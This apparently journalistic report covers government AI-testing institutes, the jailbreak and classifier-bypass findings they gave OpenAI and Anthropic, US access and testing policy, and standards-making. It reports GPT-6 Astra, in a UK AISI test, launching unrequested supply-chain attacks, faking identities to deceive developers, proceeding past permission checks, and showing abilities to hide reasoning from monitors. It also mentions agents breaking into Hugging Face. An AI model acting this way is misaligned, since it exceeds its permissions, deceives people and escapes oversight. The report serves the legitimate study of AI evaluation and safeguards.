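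UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and others to further train its classifiers, the separate AI models that screen for forbidden content. OpenAI also fixed configuration errors that let material past its moderation system. It kept the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found and used them to measure how well its monitoring worked.

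OpenAI says it triaged all these reports, sorting them by importance. It doesn't say how many of the problems it fixed or how long each fix took.

By OpenAI's account, UK AISI thought the full system had become substantially stronger. Late in the testing, UK AISI's testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only by using sophisticated techniques and setting off many alarms. OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker who did this, but it had turned off bans for the testers' accounts. The improvement therefore came partly from better detection of attackers, and a patient expert with many accounts might still have been a problem.

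The testers also had unusual access, and OpenAI notes that some of the failures would have been much harder for an outsider to discover. Fixing them was still sensible because inside information can leak, but criminals may not have been about to exploit all dozen of the reported failures.

### Claude's classifiers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mostly concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system that spots and blocks jailbreaks. Both institutes attacked several versions of it, including those protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release. Anthropic gave the institutes models with different levels of protection, documents on the system's design and known weaknesses, and direct access to the classifiers' scores. The teams were in daily contact at critical times.

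One of the five findings Anthropic describes was a weakness that let an attacker bypass early classifiers completely, which Anthropic patched. Two others involved disguised requests and led to better detection and filtering. The testers also built software that improves jailbreaks automatically, and when Anthropic published the post, it was still using the software's latest result to strengthen the safeguards.

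The most far-reaching change came after the testers developed a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's usual detection methods. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response. A redesign can address a whole class of attacks, including variations that might get around a patch for a single jailbreak. If Anthropic's description is accurate, this is the clearest known case of an institute affecting how a developer builds its safeguards.

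The post is weaker evidence in other respects. Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses were found in total or how long they took to fix. It attributes the findings to "government red-teamers", so readers can't tell how much credit belongs to each institute. Separate attribution would have been especially useful for CAISI, which got no credit for any findings in the 2026 system cards that Transformer examined.

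### Tests that gave developers little to fix

When the US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, NIST said it planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. The US and UK institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their reports in November and December 2024. Neither test seems to have led to a publicly documented change.

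This is unsurprising for o1, because the institutes tested only the model's abilities. If a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer can try to block it, but there is no obvious fix for a model being good at hacking. The developer could add safeguards or restrict access, but it would probably base that decision on many tests, including its own.

The same is true of UK AISI's results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on its simulated networks. According to Digital Watch, the institute concluded from the GPT-5.5 test that recent gains in hacking ability were not limited to one family of models. This finding is useful to a government or a bank's security team, but it doesn't identify a fault for OpenAI to correct.

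This probably explains why the best examples of fixes come from 2025, when the institutes spent months attacking safeguards. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work like this can be more valuable than a single evaluation before a release.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

UK AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra produced a finding that seemed to call for a response. Before OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026, UK AISI tested whether it would carry out supply-chain attacks. These attacks corrupt software that other people build into their own, so a single success can reach many victims.

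AI models had recently tried this against real open-source projects, including in UK AISI's own test that July, so the institute simulated the same kind of situation. It gave Astra a difficult hacking challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such behaviour, were off.

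GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to their projects. It also used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

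UK AISI published those rates on 28 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the day the model was released, had given a lower figure of 12% (60 of 499 runs). UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the later figure may come from a different set of runs.

When UK AISI told Astra more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, the number fell sharply, to 2 of 500. In its account of the July test, OpenAI points out that unclear instructions may also have contributed to that incident. A careful user can therefore prevent most of this behaviour, but many users won't think to forbid something they never expected the model to try.

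Astra was also unusual in asking the user for permission, which it did in 81% of cases, whereas the two older models never asked. It then received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 27% of cases it went ahead, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main reason for doubt is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. UK AISI couldn't rule out that Astra would behave better if it believed its targets were real. But models from another company had attacked real targets after wrongly concluding that they were simulated, so a model that misbehaves only when it thinks its targets are simulated could still attack real ones.

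### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI's main public response was to include the finding in the system card and release the model the same day. OpenAI does not appear to have said that the finding led to any change in Astra or its safeguards.

Astra did come with a new monitor that might help. It checks an agent's reasoning and actions for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. But OpenAI describes the monitor as an extension of its internal monitoring, which it had strengthened after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. UK AISI's result may have encouraged OpenAI to deploy the monitor, but there is no public evidence that it did.

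OpenAI could reasonably argue that no further change was needed, because UK AISI had switched off the classifiers and acknowledged that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. The test doesn't show whether those safeguards would have worked. The institute suggested that isolation and monitoring might also be needed, and warned that both could become less reliable as models improve.

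Even without a repair, the finding gave the public important information, because Astra looked much worse behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's test but much better behaved in OpenAI's own. OpenAI gave its models a hard hacking task and placed a tempting system nearby that they had no permission to attack. In a version of the test that OpenAI reported later in September, Sol attacked the forbidden system in 59.6% of cases and Astra never did.

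One possible explanation is that OpenAI's test closely resembled the Hugging Face incident, which the company had strong reason to prevent from recurring. Astra may have learned to stay within bounds in that kind of situation without learning to do so more generally. The two tests also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

Readers could compare the two results in the system card, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the launch announcement left out the independent findings. An institute's finding has less effect on a company's reputation when it appears only in a long technical document.

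### A warning about monitoring

UK AISI also tested how easily people could supervise Astra by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of competition maths problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the difference is real, Astra can do much more reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol without showing it in its chain of thought.

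Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote, following instructions about the form of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute didn't test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time for tests in which the model acts as an agent.

OpenAI's own tests showed a similar decline. In its system card, OpenAI promised to investigate and said it would not accept further decline beyond a limit unless it had new ways to show that a model behaves well. It released Astra anyway, partly because its tests suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. But Astra broke the rules more often than Sol in UK AISI's supply-chain test, which casts some doubt on that reason.

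UK AISI found one problem that sounds much easier to fix. Outside users see summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the full text, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to use them to monitor its own tests. There seems to be no public record of a fix.

The same pattern appeared in December 2026, when UK AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network. OpenAI responded by describing protections that already existed. It said the public version, released two weeks earlier, had stricter limits and that users needed separate verification for its cyber functions, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which cites The Guardian. The NCSC addressed its immediate request for change to the possible victims,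 asking British organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet and to stop using outdated ones.

### The cases side by side

The last column asks whether anyone other than the developer and the institute that found the problem has publicly confirmed that the change worked.

| Finding | Who reported it | Change | Time taken | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent (CAISI, 2025) | OpenAI | Both fixed | One business day | None known |
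| More than a dozen reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards (UK AISI, 2025) | OpenAI | Changes to the product, enforcement and classifiers; number of fixes not given | Work ran from May to August; no times for single fixes | None known, though UK AISI thought the system was stronger |
| A way around early Claude classifiers (CAISI and UK AISI) | Anthropic | Patched | Not given | None known |
| A universal jailbreak of Claude's safeguards (CAISI and UK AISI) | Anthropic | Safeguards restructured | Not given | None known |
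| Three other kinds of weakness in Claude's classifiers (CAISI and UK AISI) | Anthropic | Better detection and filtering for two; work continuing on the third | Not given | None known |
| Simulated supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI, 2026) | OpenAI and UK AISI | None credited to the finding | – | – |
| Abilities that could help GPT-6 Astra evade monitoring (UK AISI, 2026) | OpenAI | None credited; OpenAI promised to investigate the wider decline | – | – |
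| GPT-6.2 Astra's success on a hardened network (UK AISI, 2026) | Help Net Security | None known | – | – |

In the 2025 cases, the developers changed the products and safeguards around their models. OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers, but no developer in these cases retrained its main model because of an institute's finding.

### Has a result ever delayed a release?

There is no publicly documented case in which an institute's result delayed or stopped the release of a frontier model.

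OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first time one of its models had reached that level. It then released Astra in stages and limited access to the most sensitive cyber functions. It also paused internal work that didn't meet its new security rules. An institute might hope to bring about restrictions like these, but OpenAI attributes the rating to its own investigation, and the outside cyber tests it cites in the system card came from Irregular, a private security company.

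The institutes may still have had some effect in private. OpenAI's leaders approved Astra's release based on an internal safeguards report, and the public has seen only a summary of it. In 2025 UK AISI was attacking GPT-5's safeguards up to the release, and a company that receives a serious report three days before a launch might wait a week without outsiders knowing. A long delay to a famous model would be harder to hide, so a few short, secret delays are more likely to have happened than a major one.

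### Would the developers have found the flaws anyway?

If a developer fixes a flaw after an institute reports it, the report was useful, but the developer might have fixed the flaw anyway. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in 2025, and several outside organisations took part. Other testers might soon have found some of the flaws described in UK AISI's dozen or so reports.

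Data on the overlap between testers' findings would help to settle this. Suppose an institute finds 12 flaws, and the company's own staff, working separately, have already found nine of them. The staff then seem to catch about three-quarters of such flaws, and the institute has added three. This method can overstate the share that the staff catch, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones, but it would be much better than a simple count. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic included such figures in its post.

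Without those figures, the timing of a discovery helps show how much an institute's testing mattered. The flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are good evidence of its importance because OpenAI had already finished its checks and released the product. Flaws found in an early prototype are weaker evidence, since the company still had months to find them itself.

Developers are also getting better at attacking their own models. To test Astra, OpenAI gave automated attackers access to the model's reasoning and the company's internal policies, similar to the access UK AISI's testers had in 2025. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. It found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks, but none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

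An institute with about a hundred technical staff will struggle to compete with that on volume. It probably adds more by asking questions the developer has not asked. UK AISI's supply-chain test, for example, revealed behaviour that OpenAI's similar test had missed.

### Who is telling the story?

Almost everything known about these fixes comes from the companies that made them or the institutes that tested their models. NIST says that the two September 2025 posts describe concrete security improvements resulting from CAISI's work, and refers readers to the companies for details. UK AISI made a similar statement the day the posts appeared. OpenAI quotes UK AISI's favourable view of its safeguards. These accounts agree, but they are not independent, because the companies want to look responsible, and the institutes want credit for the fixes and need to justify their budgets.

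Still, the accounts are unlikely to be invented, because the institutes' staff know what they reported and a company that made up a fix would risk being contradicted. Selective reporting is a more serious problem. Neither a company nor an institute that depends on its goodwill has much reason to reveal that the company ignored a warning, so outsiders can't tell what share of the institutes' advice developers follow.

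Developers keep many details of their safeguards private because publishing them would help attackers, so they may have made repairs that neither they nor the testers have mentioned. The public record is therefore a poor guide to how many repairs developers have made, and a worse guide to what share of the testers' advice they accept.

Defenders of the institutes usually argue that confidentiality gets them access, and the argument has some merit. Anthropic found that deeper access let government testers discover more sophisticated weaknesses, and a company is unlikely to give its unreleased safeguards and a list of their known faults to someone who might publish them.

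An institute could disclose whether a developer fixed the flaws it found without revealing the details of the attacks. It could publish the number of serious flaws it reported to the developer, the number fixed and the typical time taken. Computer security researchers often publish the flaw itself once a fix is released. In September 2025, UK AISI and the NCSC were examining how far such practices could work for AI safeguards, according to AISI's list of publications.

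Publishing unfavourable findings also doesn't seem to have damaged UK AISI's relationship with OpenAI. The institute reported Astra's simulated attacks in September 2026 and was still able to test GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off by the start of December. Its access to Anthropic's models was less secure. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, so the institute missed the period when safeguards could still change before launch, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out.

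## What happens when access is refused or a government steps in?

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it, the institute could do little except complain. Both UK AISI and CAISI rely on voluntary agreements, so neither can force a developer to hand over a model.

### Testing by consent

No statute gives either institute a right of access. CAISI also had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Members of Congress had drafted bills to establish the centre in law, but none had passed. Such a law would make CAISI harder to close, but wouldn't necessarily require developers to cooperate with it.

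Other proposals would affect developers directly. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. It also mentions a discussion draft of a Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models. Both were still proposals in July 2026.

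Relying on consent allows close cooperation that would be hard to compel, such as the weekly meetings at which OpenAI and UK AISI worked on biological safeguards in 2025. But it also lets a developer cooperate on most models and then withhold the one that worries people most, without giving a reason.

### Mythos 5.1 goes to Americans only

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Only approved partners could use it, through the Project Glasswing programme, and their version had relaxed safeguards. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI, although similar American organisations had access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials worried that American technology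 companies were becoming more protectionist.

The Cabinet Office responded that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release on 3 September. Another American company denied the institute access at about the same time.

UK AISI had already drawn a complaint from Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September about a delay in arranging a meeting. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. It waited almost two months for a response, and the institute then proposed a date during a recess.

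De Zoete wrote to Byrne about Mythos that month, saying Anthropic had made clear at the release that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". If that was right, Anthropic had not singled out UK AISI. But he did not say whether Anthropic had chosen this restriction or the American government had asked for it. He also confirmed the Astra test and said the institute was in daily conversation with Anthropic.

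### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior American official defended the request to Politico, saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

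A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House responded immediately.

Bloomberg described the request as a change in American policy, which is hard to reconcile with the official's claim that it applied to every new model. UK AISI's test of Astra doesn't show which account is right, because American testers may have examined Astra first. The public record doesn't show who tested it first.

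It is also unclear whether the White House was behind the Mythos 5.1 refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that the American request led Anthropic to withhold the model. That is plausible and would fit de Zoete's account of a general restriction on foreign access, but it is unconfirmed. Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave no explanation, and the request became public three weeks after the model's launch.

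The news came at an awkward time for Andy Burnham, who was at the United Nations General Assembly in New York, proposing a leading role for UK AISI in AI safety and describing Britain as an "honest broker" between countries. Trump had quickly dismissed the idea of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

### How access came back

On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without falling out with the White House. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). LBC credits the change to lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's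 Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported.

The reports of the request and its reversal came 17 days apart, but the restriction may have lasted longer, because the White House must have made the request before Politico learned of it. If LBC is right about Mythos 5.1, American pressure had kept models from UK AISI for about 40 days.

How much access UK AISI lost is also uncertain. Ministers never confirmed any loss beyond Mythos 5.1, and no developer has publicly said that it complied with the request. Narayan's announcement doesn't prove that access fully returned, because he named only a Google model, whereas the reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI clearly resumed or continued its cooperation, since UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December. There seems to be no equivalent public evidence for Anthropic's newest models.

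Access came back too late for some models to be tested before launch. The models launched on 22 September had been out for 19 days by 11 October.

### Who controls access?

A developer decides whether to share an unreleased model, but its home government can influence that decision much more than a foreign institute can. As far as anyone has reported, the White House only made a request, much as UK AISI does. But the American government had other ways to put pressure on the companies. In June it had used export restrictions to block foreign users from two Anthropic models, so a company would think carefully before refusing its request.

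Britain had less bargaining power. UK AISI offers developers useful, skilled testing for free, but a company can release a model without it. LBC reported that access returned because a minister lobbied Washington. Narayan acknowledged Britain's weak position when he said that it had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" while relying on another country's technology.

The American position has a reasonable security argument behind it. Thieves could do a lot of damage with an unreleased model that is good at hacking, and every organisation with a copy or access gives them another target. Bloomberg reported that the administration wanted to make sure models were secure before partners received them. A short American review followed by a British one would address this concern with few drawbacks.

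Companies are in a hurry to launch their models. If American testers take most of the time between a model's completion and its launch, UK AISI may get a few days or nothing. UK AISI, the world's best-funded institute, would then do much of its work on models that were already public, while first access would go to an American centre that has far fewer staff and has stopped publishing its results.

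### CAISI's directors and its silence

In April, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director of CAISI and lost the job after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take it. Tom's Hardware, citing The Washington Post, reports that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, with which the administration was in a bitter dispute.

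Chris Fall replaced him but resigned after a few months. By November CAISI still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News.

CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The exact date isn't public, but the halt probably began in July or August, because CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and Congress began asking about the halt in August. The halt doesn't seem to cover everything CAISI writes. NIST appears to have published CAISI's guide to handling incidents after the halt began, since the guide's title contains "Super Intelligence", a term that federal agencies adopted only after Trump's order of 29 September.

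Nothing in CAISI's original arrangements prevented such a halt. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic included no terms for informing the public about tests and their results. The centre's leaders had chosen to publish, and new leaders could reverse that choice.

Since April, control has also shifted towards the White House. CNA reports that around the time Burns left, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. ABC News later reported, citing two former government officials, that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to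 a White House office.

### Lost independence or greater weight?

Critics fear that officials close to the president could suppress or soften findings that embarrass the technology industry, and that politics could interfere with decisions on serious matters such as biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that advises on science policy, argued that such institutions need nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

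The argument for the planned move is that a small centre inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore. Officials who report to the White House could get their findings to decision-makers, and might also get more money. A White House official gave a similar reason, blaming coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The argument is serious, because whatever CAISI found in Mythos seems to have had little effect on the government's decision to restrict it.

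Both could be true, because CAISI could gain influence inside the government while outsiders lose their reasons to trust it. So far there is more evidence that it has lost independence. Burns reportedly lost his job because of his former employer, and the public reports stopped. The evidence that CAISI has gained influence is mostly plans and predictions. A published CAISI report that found serious faults in a leading American model would be the clearest sign that the critics were wrong. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't provide that evidence, because both models are Chinese.

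Cairncross's White House office asked developers to keep new models from UK AISI, and he was also due to oversee senior officials from the American centre that tests such models. He could therefore affect both which government tests a model first and what happens to the American results.

### Executive Order 14409

The administration's main plan for testing models before release is Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. In early May, the press had reported that Mythos had prompted him to consider mandatory reviews. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he was due to sign a broader draft order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR, a lobbying firm, called the voluntary version a workable starting point.

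Much of the order concerns the defence of government computers. The part on testing, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works as follows:

1. Three agencies develop a classified way to measure how good AI models are at hacking. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
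2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property.
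4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure use the model to strengthen their defences before attackers can use it.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. They are also a maximum, and a developer that offered the government a week would still comply with the order.

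Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing or to require official clearance before release. But he did not change agencies' existing legal powers, so the government can still restrict a model under other laws.

The order covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI tests for biological risks, but Trump gave it no role by name. The order requires the three lead agencies to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and leaves the decision on each model to the NSA. CNA reports that CAISI nevertheless plays a part in the administration's testing framework.

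Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but says the structures it creates are significant. CAISI had already tested unreleased models under the same administration, so the paper is mistaken in calling the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. The order added the NSA's involvement and a formal period for government review.

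### How voluntary is it?

Developers can legally ignore the framework. The Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and that the government might use too narrow a definition or have too little time to find the risks. It also noted that federal systems holding sensitive details about several companies' models would be a tempting target for spies and criminals.

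But a company might not feel free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider the order alongside the government's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to one of its models. A developer that saw this might reasonably prefer a 30-day review to the risk of being told to suspend a model after launch. There is no public list of participants, so outsiders can't tell how many developers have made that choice.

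At the start of August, a White House official said the government had completed the framework by its deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Talks on the next steps were under way. The government doesn't appear to have published the framework, and it had planned from the start to classify the benchmarks. A company outside the arrangement therefore can't know how close its model is to the threshold unless the government tells it.

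### One agency sets the test and applies it

Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, criticised the order in October. The Federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. No outside experts can check the result, so nobody else would be able to notice if the benchmark were poor or the agency misjudged a model.

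There was also no public definition of a covered frontier model and no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The lack of criteria matters commercially as well as for safety, because a bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its rivals can repair its systems first. The rivals have no way to tell why they weren't given it.

Liu proposed two remedies. The first is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres don't depend on money from AI developers, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The second is for NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners.

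An extra assessor would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review. Liu accepts this but considers the delay manageable because the centres already work under contract to the Defense Department. Those contracts would also limit the centres' independence, because the NSA, whose work they would be checking, is part of the same department. They would still be better than no check, particularly for technical errors.

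Combining the two roles isn't unusual. The American road safety regulator also does both, but it publishes its results, so carmakers, insurers and academics can argue with them. The NSA has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn from them. It could still publish totals, such as how many models it had assessed and designated.

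### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new White House task force on AI. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, has no background in the technology industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He said Trump had insisted on keeping the United States ahead in AI, and argued that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries.

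The Super Intelligence Force has three vice chairs, who are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's research and engineering office. Sacks, whose concerns had reportedly helped to block the May draft order, takes part from outside government, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The Force began by telling developers on 9 October that they must report security incidents involving their models. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Its first case concerned an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test.

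The demand probably has little legal backing. Under its reported charter, the Force is to examine whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. Officials wouldn't need to examine that if a general duty already existed. Developers may comply anyway, for the same reasons they might accept a voluntary review.

The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day clock. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports three other pieces of business:

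- The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".
- Emil Michael, the vice chair from the Pentagon, will build a system through which developers can warn the government about incidents.
- Clayton and Cairncross will lead a group on the voluntary accord that AI executives signed in September.

The White House said participants in the meeting didn't discuss any new laws or rules. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, so the Force's recommendations may still be months away. No later decision by the Force seems to have become public by December.

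The Force's idea of independently verifying companies' safety claims could matter a great deal to CAISI. Scott Kupor, the vice chair from the personnel office, said the government shouldn't simply wait for companies to report on their own safety work. He told CNBC that the Force was considering how officials could do the verification, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. One option was for outside auditors to report to company boards while the government kept the power to check and enforce.

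The government already had a centre, CAISI, that could do some of this checking. Kupor spoke on the day the press reported the plan to move CAISI's senior officials to the White House. The Force might recommend giving CAISI the money and authority to verify companies' claims, which would support the view that moving closer to the president made it more influential. But so far the administration has given the important new jobs to others, with the NSA designating models and a Pentagon official building the incident system.

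The Justice Department has also set up a Super Intelligence Task Force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI cases and to deal with Clayton's group. Its stated aims include protecting American AI from misuse by foreign governments and criminals, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The department will also write guidance for prosecutors on evaluating companies' compliance measures, which could give developers a reason to keep good records of their testing. It announced the task force only on 5 November, and the effect is still unknown.

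Democrats in Congress doubt that task forces are enough. Representative Lori Trahan complained that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Events in 2026 partly support her complaint. The White House could start and stop its restrictions on British testing without any public decision, and CAISI could stop publishing without breaking any known promise. A future administration could drop the 30-day review just as easily.

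## What do AI standards require, and do frontier developers follow them?

A government can start or drop a testing arrangement within weeks, as the White House did with its restriction on British testing. Standards last longer because a committee has to follow a formal procedure to change or withdraw one. But they take years to write, and frontier models go out of date in months.

### How ISO and IEC make a standard

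ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish their AI standards jointly. Their members are national standards bodies, and only these bodies can vote. OpenAI, for example, has no vote, but its staff can help write the text. Countries that take an active part in a committee are called its participating members.

The two organisations now share a single rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, in which ISO/IEC (2026) set out these steps:

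1. Proposal: A national body or the committee's own secretariat usually proposes the standard. Participating members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of the votes must be in favour, and at least five members (four in a small committee) must supply experts to work on it.
2. Drafting: A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it until they reach a consensus.
3. Comments: Committee members have 8 to 16 weeks to comment. The committee has to respond to every comment, and it may write several more drafts before the chair decides that members broadly agree.
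4. Enquiry vote: All national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on the draft, including those that took no part in writing it.
5. Final vote: National bodies have six weeks to accept or reject the final text. The committee can skip this vote if the draft passed the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes.
6. Publication: Staff correct any errors and publish the standard within six weeks.

A draft passes the enquiry or final vote if at least two-thirds of participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, nor do votes against without technical reasons.

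Suppose 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote on a draft standard. If 21 participating members vote in favour and nine against, support among them is 70%, which is enough. If one of the other countries also votes against, exactly a quarter of the 40 votes are negative, and the draft still passes. An 11th vote against would defeat it. A fairly small group of countries can therefore block a standard, which gives committees a reason to avoid strict requirements that several countries would dislike.

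### How many models come and go in three years?

At their default lengths, the voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks. A committee could cut this to about 20 weeks by shortening the first vote and skipping the optional steps, but the experts would still need time to write the text.

ISO and IEC cancel a standards project that hasn't reached the final vote after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. An older ISO planning guide gave three years as the default timeline and two years as the accelerated option.

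Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time that a model stays the most capable at seven weeks in 2026. If every lead lasted seven weeks, the most capable model would change about 22 times during the 36-month project, or about 15 times under the accelerated two-year option. These numbers are rough, because a few unusually long leads would reduce them without affecting the median much.

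The delay matters little for a rule that a company must put somebody in charge of AI risk, which makes as much sense after 22 changes as before. But a requirement to use a particular hacking test might be useless by the time it is published. UK AISI's hacking range The Last Ones was first beaten in April 2026, and OpenAI's models later beat a much harder one. The slow procedure therefore favours general rules about management over specific tests of models.

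The rulebook partly allows for this problem. Committees can spend up to two years studying a technology that is too immature for a standard. If members can't agree on a full standard in time, they can publish a technical specification instead. If companies would adopt something else before the standard arrived, the committee must cancel the project or turn it into another kind of document.

### NIST's quicker route

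NIST can publish guidance without countries voting on it. Its staff write a draft and publish it for anyone to comment on. They then decide for themselves which comments to accept and revise the text, sometimes through a second public draft.

NIST has developed its AI guidance much faster. It asked for ideas for its AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published the first edition about 18 months later, in January 2023. It published the final version of its generative AI profile in July 2024, about three months after the public draft.

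The disadvantage is that a government can redirect one agency's guidance more easily than an ISO standard, which an American president can't order changed. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

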